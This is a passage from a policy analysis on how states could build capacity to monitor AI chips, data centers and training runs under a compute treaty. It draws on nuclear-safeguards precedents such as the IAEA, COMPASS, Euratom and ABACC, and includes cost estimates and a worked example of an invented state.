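| Site list | Yearly check of the grid company's largest new customers | All sites above 500 kilowatts | All sites above 500 kilowatts | Factories, and any large data centers |
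| Chip records | Imports and transit | Full register and stock balance | Full register and stock balance | Factory output and exports first |
| Inspectors | Two or three, borrowed when needed | 14 in the earlier 50-site example | Depends on the number of sites | A few, mainly at factories |
| Audits of training runs | None | Last | Early, because the developers' staff and records are at home | None, unless it also hosts large sites |

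### How states account for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the best precedent for building this capacity. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state must set up a system to account for its nuclear material. The system measures the material that facilities receive, produce, ship or lose and compiles a report of the country's holdings, according to a tutorial by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. The state sends the report to the IAEA, whose inspectors check it.

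The IAEA therefore starts from the state's figures. Its annual report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), acknowledges that the effectiveness of the agency's work depends largely on these national systems. A chip register and stock balance would serve the same purpose for compute.

### Advisory missions and COMPASS

Many national nuclear authorities lack laws, expertise or money, and some lack the legal power to oversee the facilities they report on. A state can ask the IAEA for an advisory mission, known as ISSAS. The mission's experts and national officials examine six areas:

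- laws and regulations
- accounting and reporting
- import and export controls
- information management
- domestic inspections and help for IAEA inspectors
- staff, money and training.

Only the accounting methods would need much rewriting for AI chips.

Since 2020 the IAEA has also run COMPASS, a program that helps a few states at a time over several years. According to the IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle*, the pilot included Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan, and Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined in January 2024. An advisory mission identifies what each state needs. The IAEA and the government agree on a work plan with a timetable, and the IAEA then matches the state with up to three partner countries with suitable experience.

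The pilot delivered 96 activities in seven states, or about 14 each, according to the IAEA's *COMPASS*. A Malaysian official quoted there calls the program a "game changer" that in two years helped her department review regulations, write technical guidelines and license conditions, and improve training. The IAEA also reports new laws, regulations or procedures across the seven states. This evidence comes from the provider and a satisfied recipient, and it doesn't show whether the states became better at noticing missing material. The IAEA plans a long-term evaluation.

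Malaysian officials who have just written license conditions and inspection guidelines for nuclear material could help write similar ones for data centers that house AI chips.

COMPASS starts slowly. It delivered 16 activities in 2024, half of them kick-off events and meetings with the four governments, and Bolivia's advisory mission finished only in March 2025, 14 months into the cycle. The stock of chips is growing too fast for a compute program to wait that long. A state should pass its law and start keeping import records while the experts are still assessing everything else.

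The IAEA's progress brief gives no total cost. Nine countries had contributed money to the current cycle, including Saudi Arabia, which received help in the pilot. The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but improving state systems is one of 17 top priorities that especially need outside support, according to *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). The shortage extends beyond COMPASS. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* put the unfunded part of its verification work at €69.1 million for those two years, up from €45.7 million in 2018–2019. A compute treaty should fund assistance from its regular budget, or poorer states will have duties from the first day but get help only when a donor volunteers.

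Two smaller projects give some idea of the cost. The European Commission's *Provision of education and training in Nuclear Safeguards* lists a €700,000 contract to train nuclear regulators between 2019 and 2024. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Belgium supports civilian nuclear development through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* records a €100,000 contribution to help states carry out safeguards and nuclear accounting.

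### Lighter duties for states with few chips

Most countries have little or no nuclear material, and the IAEA has long asked less of them. Its small quantities protocol, which dates from 1974, suspends many of the duties in a safeguards agreement. The original version suspended too many. A state did not have to send an initial report on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA could not carry out checks there, so the agency had to take the state's word that it had almost none.

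In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a stricter text. The new text suspends fewer duties and strengthens declarations and inspections, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. But the IAEA had to agree on the change with each state separately, and 21 states still had the original version in operation at the end of 2023, as did 13 in June 2025. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether those states are meeting their obligations.

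A compute treaty could offer profile A states a similar protocol without repeating the mistake. These states could do without machine-learning engineers, permanent inspectors, detailed site reports and audits of training runs. They would still need the short law, import and transit records, and a yearly declaration that they have no large sites. Treaty inspectors could check that declaration.

The exemption should also end automatically. Saudi Arabia announced in September 2023 that it would give up its small quantities protocol, and two months later the IAEA's director general said the country's new research reactor was almost complete, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). For compute, full duties could begin when a government approves a large data center. The government would then have about two years to hire and train inspectors while the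 center is built.

### Requests that nobody answers

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws and controls that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A state that needs help can write to the Council's 1540 Committee. The UN's crime and justice research institute describes the committee as a clearing house that matches requests with offers (UNICRI, 2024). The committee doesn't carry out assistance projects itself, so a request goes unmet if no donor takes it up.

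The UN 1540 Committee included its matchmaking role in a comprehensive review, which the Security Council gave it until November 2022 to complete. Matchmaking also depends on states asking for help, and some states with gaps in their laws may never ask.

COMPASS avoids part of this problem because experts examine the state's system before anyone looks for a donor. A ministry that has never monitored compute may not know whether it needs a customs analyst or a power engineer, and a donor can do little with a general request for "capacity building". A compute secretariat should send an adviser to help write the request, publish how long each request has waited, and pay for the work from its own funds if no donor has come forward after, say, six months.

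### What help exists for AI

Existing AI assistance for governments serves purposes other than monitoring computing power and developers. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of government AI institutes in November 2024, with Kenya as the only African member. The network's joint work has been on testing models. UNESCO helps governments assess whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI. Development banks lend for digital infrastructure and skills. The US State Department's program on export controls and border security comes closest to building monitoring capacity, since it has trained foreign customs and licensing officials to recognize controlled goods.

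None of these programs was set up to teach officials to find data centers, keep a chip register or check training runs. An unpublicized bilateral project may do some of this, but no treaty organization exists to run an equivalent of COMPASS. The quickest improvement would be to add AI servers and serial numbers to customs courses, which already reach the right officials.

### A five-year budget

Take the earlier profile B state with 50 large sites and a planned staff of 40. Assume that:

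- ordinary posts cost $60,000 a year each and grow from 12 in the first year to 24 in the second and 36 from the third
- machine-learning engineers cost $300,000 each, with one in the second year, two in the third and four after that
- outside training costs $300,000 a year for three years, then $100,000
- secure computers and a chip register cost $600,000 in the first year, power meters and a practice server cost $700,000 in the second, and upkeep costs $200,000 a year after that
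- satellite images cost $50,000 a year
- each inspection trip costs $2,400, with 50 trips in the second year and 100 a year after that
- in the last two years, the authority repeats parts of two training runs a year, at the $313,000 each estimated earlier.

| Thousands of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and office costs | 720 | 1,740 | 2,760 | 3,360 | 3,360 | 11,940 |
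| Outside training | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Equipment and images | 650 | 750 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 2,150 |
| Inspection travel | 0 | 120 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 840 |
| Repeating parts of training runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 626 | 626 | 1,252 |
| Total | 1,670 | 2,910 | 3,550 | 4,576 | 4,576 | 17,282 |

The total is about $17 million, and pay is the largest uncertainty. If ordinary posts cost $90,000 instead of $60,000, the total rises to $21.6 million. The engineers and the repeated training runs together cost about $4.6 million, roughly a quarter of the budget, and nearly all of that comes in the last three years.

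If license fees covered the costs from the third year on, donors or the treasury would have to provide only the $4.6 million for the first two years. The fee would eventually have to reach about $92,000 per site, which a site renting out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each earns in less than five hours.

### Ways that help can go wrong

Some of the inspectors a government trains will leave for the companies they inspect. If a fifth leave each year, about seven of a class of 14 will remain after three years. A single round of foreign workshops would soon lose much of its value, so the authority needs its own course, repeated every year. *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS)* (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2022) reports that partner countries in the initiative have helped states design national training programs for this purpose. The authority could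 also require anyone who leaves within two years to repay part of the cost of training.

Donors may favor their own suppliers and rules. The EU awarded its €700,000 training contract to a French public institute after negotiating with a single bidder. The institute may well have been the best choice, but a similar arrangement for AI could leave a country with inspectors who know only one donor's chips and export rules. American trainers, for example, might teach officials to track chips under US controls but not Huawei's. A common fund would weaken the link between donor and supplier, especially if the recipient approved the work plan before anyone chose a trainer. The fund should pay only for courses that cover every major brand of chip.

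Aid can also reward delay if a government that improves quickly loses its funding. The treaty body could pay in stages as the authority passes practical tests, and keep paying part of the upkeep after it has passed them all. It should not tie payments to workshop attendance. One of the IAEA's targets for the COMPASS pilot was to complete 100 percent of the planned activities, but meeting a target like that would not show that officials can find a missing chip.

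The most serious objection is that a government could use these skills against its own citizens. Chip counts reveal little about individuals, but customer records could show that a newspaper or an opposition party is renting servers. The law should therefore require reports only on customers with large clusters, exclude the contents of their files, and keep the records from the police unless a court orders otherwise. An outside auditor should review who has searched the records.

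Those rules would not restrain a government that controls its courts. In such a country, donors could limit their help to finding sites and counting chips, and the treaty could require operators to send customer records directly to treaty inspectors. The national authority would be less capable, but donors would not have helped the government build a list of everyone who rents a server.

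## Sharing the monitoring between states

Sending customer records straight to treaty inspectors would take one job away from the national authority, and states could share some of its other jobs. One analyst can study satellite images of several countries. A machine-learning engineer who can read training logs may have only a few large runs a year to check in any one host state. But some work depends on a state's power over its own territory. If an operator refuses to cooperate, the host state normally has to force entry, seize the chips and prosecute.

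There are four main ways to share the rest:

| Arrangement | Who collects the data | Who sees it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectorate, such as Euratom | A regional body, from operators and its own inspectors | The regional body | The regional body can penalize companies; national authorities enforce entry |
| Joint bilateral agency, such as ABACC | The agency, using each country's inspectors to check the other | The agency, which answers to both governments | Each government on its own soil; the other can suspend the agreement |
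| International secretariat, such as the IAEA's | The host reports, and the secretariat's inspectors check | The secretariat, which reports its findings to member states | Member states can apply pressure; the host acts on the ground |
| Data from chip-exporting states | The exporter's government, from its companies | That government, and the host if the two agree | The exporter can stop supplies; the host can seize chips |

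### A regional inspectorate: Euratom

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, dates from a 1957 treaty and covers the EU's member states. The European Commission runs its inspections. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) requires operators of nuclear plants to declare each plant's basic technical characteristics, describe the site, submit a program of activities and keep accounts of their nuclear material. Operators report directly to the Commission, so a national ministry with few experts does not have to compile the figures first.

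The treaty gives Euratom's inspectors access at all times to the places, records and people they need. If an operator turns them away, the Commission can obtain an order from the EU's Court of Justice, and the national authorities must then get the inspectors in. The Commission can also penalize the operator by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial help or nuclear material, or putting the plant under outside management for up to four months, as it did with a German fuel plant in 1990.

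The IAEA also inspects nuclear sites in the EU. Since 1992 it has shared equipment and inspection work with Euratom, but each reaches its own conclusions.

A similar body for AI chips would do most of the technical work for a host state. The EU could create one more easily than other regions because its members already accept a common court and a Commission with power over companies. Southeast Asian countries have no regional body of this kind, although they host many of the data centers in question.

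### Two countries inspecting each other: ABACC

Argentina and Brazil share nuclear inspections without a common court. In 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programs, they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. A document at the United Nations describes these reciprocal inspections as having no parallel in the world.

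The agency is small, with 12 professional staff, six from each country, and 11 support staff, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). A commission with two members from each country supervises them. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries and join the agency only for particular missions. In 2024 the agency had 100 inspectors on its list and called on 55.

| 2024 | Sites in Argentina | Sites in Brazil | Total |
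|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Inspections and visits to check plant designs | 91 | 82 | 173 |
| Of these, unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, ABACC, reports that it carried out 119 inspections in 2025 with 98 inspectors on its list. Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but took up 71 percent of the inspectors' time, partly because a transfer of spent fuel at the Angra 2 power plant required inspectors on site almost continuously from April to September. A shared pool of inspectors for AI sites would face similar surges when an operator moved or replaced thousands of chips.

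ABACC works alongside the IAEA under a four-way agreement that took effect in 1994. The two agencies share cameras and measuring equipment, audit records together and coordinate their visits. They also train inspectors together, and ABACC reports that one course on Brazil's uranium enrichment plants had six from each agency. Marzo (2025), then ABACC's secretary, counted more than 3,500 inspections since ABACC began, most of them with the IAEA.

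If ABACC found a serious breach by one country, the other could suspend or end the agreement and notify the United Nations. Both countries take that threat seriously because each wants to keep inspecting its neighbor. ABACC itself could not send police or close a plant.

Malaysia and Singapore would be well suited to share a similar agency for AI chips. At the hypothetical site in Johor, Malaysia can count the chips, while Singapore can demand the operator's contracts and usage logs. A joint agency could compare the two sets of records without waiting for one government to ask the other.

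ABACC's practice of borrowing inspectors from industry would be harder to copy, because engineers on loan from cloud companies would be inspecting their employers' competitors. A joint chip agency would need to hire inspectors itself or borrow them from regulators and universities.

### An international secretariat: the draft treaty

The most detailed AI proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. A Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections, under an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China.

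The draft would have each state find the chips on its own territory, with outside help if it wanted, while other states checked that it had not missed or hidden any. The authors rated how useful various methods would be for each job:

| Method | Host looking for chips | Other states checking the host |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections of clusters of 100 or more H100-equivalents | Very useful | Very useful |
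| Electricity monitoring, for clusters of 10,000 or more | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Interviews with staff, for clusters of 100 or more | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations against sellers of small clusters | Very useful | No rating |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, not trial results. The lower rating for electricity monitoring by the host looks too harsh, because a host can read the grid company's customer list, while a foreign government may have only satellite images of power lines.

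After the initial inventory, each state would update its register of clusters at least every 90 days. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the training code before work began, so the host state would not need its own machine-learning engineers to approve it. But the host would still have to report and halt any illegal run it discovered, and create an agency to enforce the draft's limits on AI research.

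Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council agreed, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, while a small host could not. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it.

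Later work has mostly addressed particular parts of the problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with limits on research, and proposes that a verification authority employ the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing verification methods first in export control, where they would be useful even without a treaty. One such method compares a buyer's declared use of its chips with its line of business. A hotel chain that ordered 10,000 chips, for example, would need to explain why.

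### Checking data that nobody wants to share

A secretariat could employ engineers to read training logs, but a developer may refuse to show them its code, and a military almost certainly will. To get around this, Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the parties to an agreement jointly build and guard a neutral data center.

The check would work in four steps:

1. Hardware at the monitored site calculates a cryptographic commitment, which works like a hash of the code and data in use and does not reveal them.
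2. The site's owner sends the data itself to the neutral center in encrypted form.
3. The center confirms that the data matches the commitment, then tests whether the computation followed the rules, for example by repeating part of it.
4. The center releases only the result, so inspectors learn whether the run complied without seeing the model.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new network devices that record all traffic. By one estimate, such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, because they do not need the most advanced chip factories. Adding new features to the AI chips themselves would take several years.

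Harack and colleagues estimate that states could verify rules on data center computations "within a few years" if there is serious investment and political will, and if the parties inspect and continuously monitor all the hardware involved. The neutral center would also have to withstand extremely sophisticated attacks. In 2025 Harack and colleagues still listed a realistic plan for building the center among the research to be done, so governments should not assume that the few years began when the report was published.

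The system would spare a host state most of the expert work of checking training runs. The host would still have to get the devices installed and keep inspectors' seals intact. It would also need a permit condition requiring customers to send their data to the neutral center, because the code and data in Johor belong to a Chinese developer and Malaysia cannot offer them on the developer's behalf. If the center reported a violation, somebody in Malaysia would have to stop the run.

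### Data from exporters and an international chip register

Exporting states already have some of the data that hosts lack. The US government receives monthly reports on certain chip shipments to American-run sites, and Malaysia has asked the US for a list of buyers. US law generally keeps export license information confidential but lets the Commerce Secretary release it in the national interest. The US government could therefore share these records, though a host would do better to get a standing agreement than to ask for each list separately.

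With a list from the exporting country, the host country would not need to persuade dozens of foreign suppliers to send serial numbers, but it would still have to match the list to its own customs entries and find the chips. A U.S. list would leave out most chips made by Huawei, so the host would also need China's records.

An international register would combine these lists and catch movements that national registers miss. Suppose Malaysia registers 1,000 chips in January and Indonesia registers 200 of the same chips in March. Each country's register looks correct on its own. A secretariat that held both would see the duplicate serial numbers and ask whether anyone had reported a transfer. If the 200 chips had gone to a country outside the treaty, the secretariat would see no duplicates, and inspectors would have to discover that the chips were missing from Malaysia.

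Most users would not need to see the whole register. A host could see every entry for its own territory, and other parties could see only national totals. A customs officer who found a suspicious server could enter its serial numbers and learn only whether another country had registered them. The secretariat's inspectors would need full access, so the secretariat would have to log every search.

### What Tarvia would still have to do

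Tarvia, the invented state with 50 large data centers, could not explain a gap of 1,500 chips, missed a site in a former textile mill and had nobody who could judge a training log. Suppose it now gets shipment data from the United States, satellite alerts from a treaty secretariat and inspectors from a regional pool.

The shipment data show that 1,500 unregistered chips went to a company with no declared site. A month later, the secretariat reports new cooling equipment beside the mill. Neither clue shows who is using the building, so Tarvian officials ask the grid company who pays for the connection. The grid company tells them that a subsidiary of the company that bought the chips pays for it.

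Tarvia then orders an inspection, and four inspectors from the regional pool fly in. They find the 1,500 chips and another 6,000 made in China, which appear in neither the American data nor Tarvia's customs records. Outside help has found the site and counted its contents, but Tarvia still has to:

- obtain a warrant if the operator refuses entry, and send police if it ignores the warrant
- give the visiting inspectors visas and the legal right to open servers
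- order the operator to stop the machines and preserve their logs
- seal the chips or remove them, which would mean moving more than 100 tonnes of servers
- prosecute the company and defend the seizure in court
- declare the site to the treaty organization.

A Tarvian official should watch the inspectors read the serial numbers, because international inspectors often have legal immunity and may not be available to testify at a trial months later.

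Even routine visits need local staff. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) consults operators before IAEA inspections, oversees preparations at their sites and accompanies the inspectors where necessary. If one Tarvian official spent five days on each of 100 visits a year, including preparation, the work would take 500 person-days a year, or three posts.

Sharing would cut Tarvia's planned staff from 40 to about 24:

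| Job | Alone | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors or escorts | 14 | 3 |
| Analysts | 7 | 7 |
| People searching for sites | 3 | 1 |
| Machine-learning engineers | 4 | 1 |
| Security specialists | 3 | 3 |
| Lawyers | 3 | 3 |
| Management and reports | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 24 |

Tarvia would save less money than these figures suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as usable now but labor-intensive, and the regional inspectors would still have to do the same 2,400 person-days of work. At $60,000 a post, Tarvia's share would be $840,000 a year. If ten states shared eight machine-learning engineers at $300,000 each, Tarvia would pay another $240,000. Its total bill would fall from about $3.4 million to $2.8 million, mainly because it would share the engineers.

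A pool would still help Tarvia find staff, since it would no longer have to hire 14 inspectors from a small labor market. Visiting inspectors would also have less to fear from a powerful local company.

### Dependence on Washington and Beijing

Outside help could leave Tarvia relying on the American and Chinese governments, the two with the most at stake. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google alone owns about a quarter. An American shipment list might leave out chips bound for a US military contractor, and a Chinese list might have similar gaps. Tarvia could not detect these omissions without other records.

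The draft treaty would increase this dependence. The United States and China would fund the technical body, choose its director and be able to veto its decisions. Tarvia would save money but have little influence over those decisions. If smaller states paid for their own regional pool of experts, they would have people who could question what the two powers told them.

Tarvia should also keep its own import-reporting law and ask inspectors to compare a sample of chips in the halls with the exporters' lists. If inspectors regularly found chips that no exporter had listed, Tarvia would know that at least one list was incomplete.

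### Trade secrets and military sites

Under the draft treaty, inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the technical body must protect commercial secrets. But the body must also give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. Each government would learn where the other country's companies keep their chips in Tarvia, so those companies would have good reason to oppose the treaty or build elsewhere.

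A secretariat could reduce the risk by sending other governments only totals and unresolved discrepancies. It is doubtful that the United States and China would accept this, because the draft gives them the raw data so that they do not have to trust the secretariat. The neutral data center would ease that conflict for training data, but it would not hide where the chips are.

Military sites are difficult to monitor, even for established nuclear agencies. Euratom's inspections do not cover material set aside for defense, and Brazil has been negotiating special procedures with the IAEA for the fuel of its planned nuclear-powered submarine. The draft AI treaty covers military sites, but at sensitive ones it allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI chips away from other secret equipment. They also suggest studying whether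 states could verify data centers in containers before a military moved them to undisclosed locations.

Exempting military sites altogether would leave a large gap. A base with 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days at the speed assumed earlier. If Tarvia hosted a foreign base, it might have no right to enter. Unless the base generated its own power, Tarvia could still meter the electricity going in and refuse to connect a supply large enough for a major cluster.

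### When a partner leaves

Shared monitoring can also stop suddenly. After military attacks on Iran, the IAEA decided by the end of June 2025 to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025). By November they had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but the IAEA's director general said full inspections had not resumed. Inspections can be interrupted even when the host cooperates fully. An EU statement reports that the agency has been unable to verify some of Ukraine's declared nuclear material because of conditions outside Ukraine's control.

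An exporter might also stop sharing data during a trade dispute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points to the START nuclear treaty, which required six months' notice of withdrawal. A similar notice period for chip data would give a host time to start collecting serial numbers from importers itself. Without new data, the host's records would quickly go out of date. If its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, a six-month-old list would cover only about 55 percent of them.

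When Britain left Euratom in 2020, its experienced nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), took over checking the country's civilian nuclear material. A state that had handed all its chip monitoring to others would have no domestic agency ready to take over that monitoring if it left the arrangement.

The host should therefore keep its own copy of everything its partners send and have its officials join inspections, so that some of them learn to do them. It also matters who owns the equipment. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras at Argentine and Brazilian nuclear sites, so it would still have more than half of them if the IAEA left. A regional chip pool could likewise own its cameras and seals, and train at least two people in each member state to use them.
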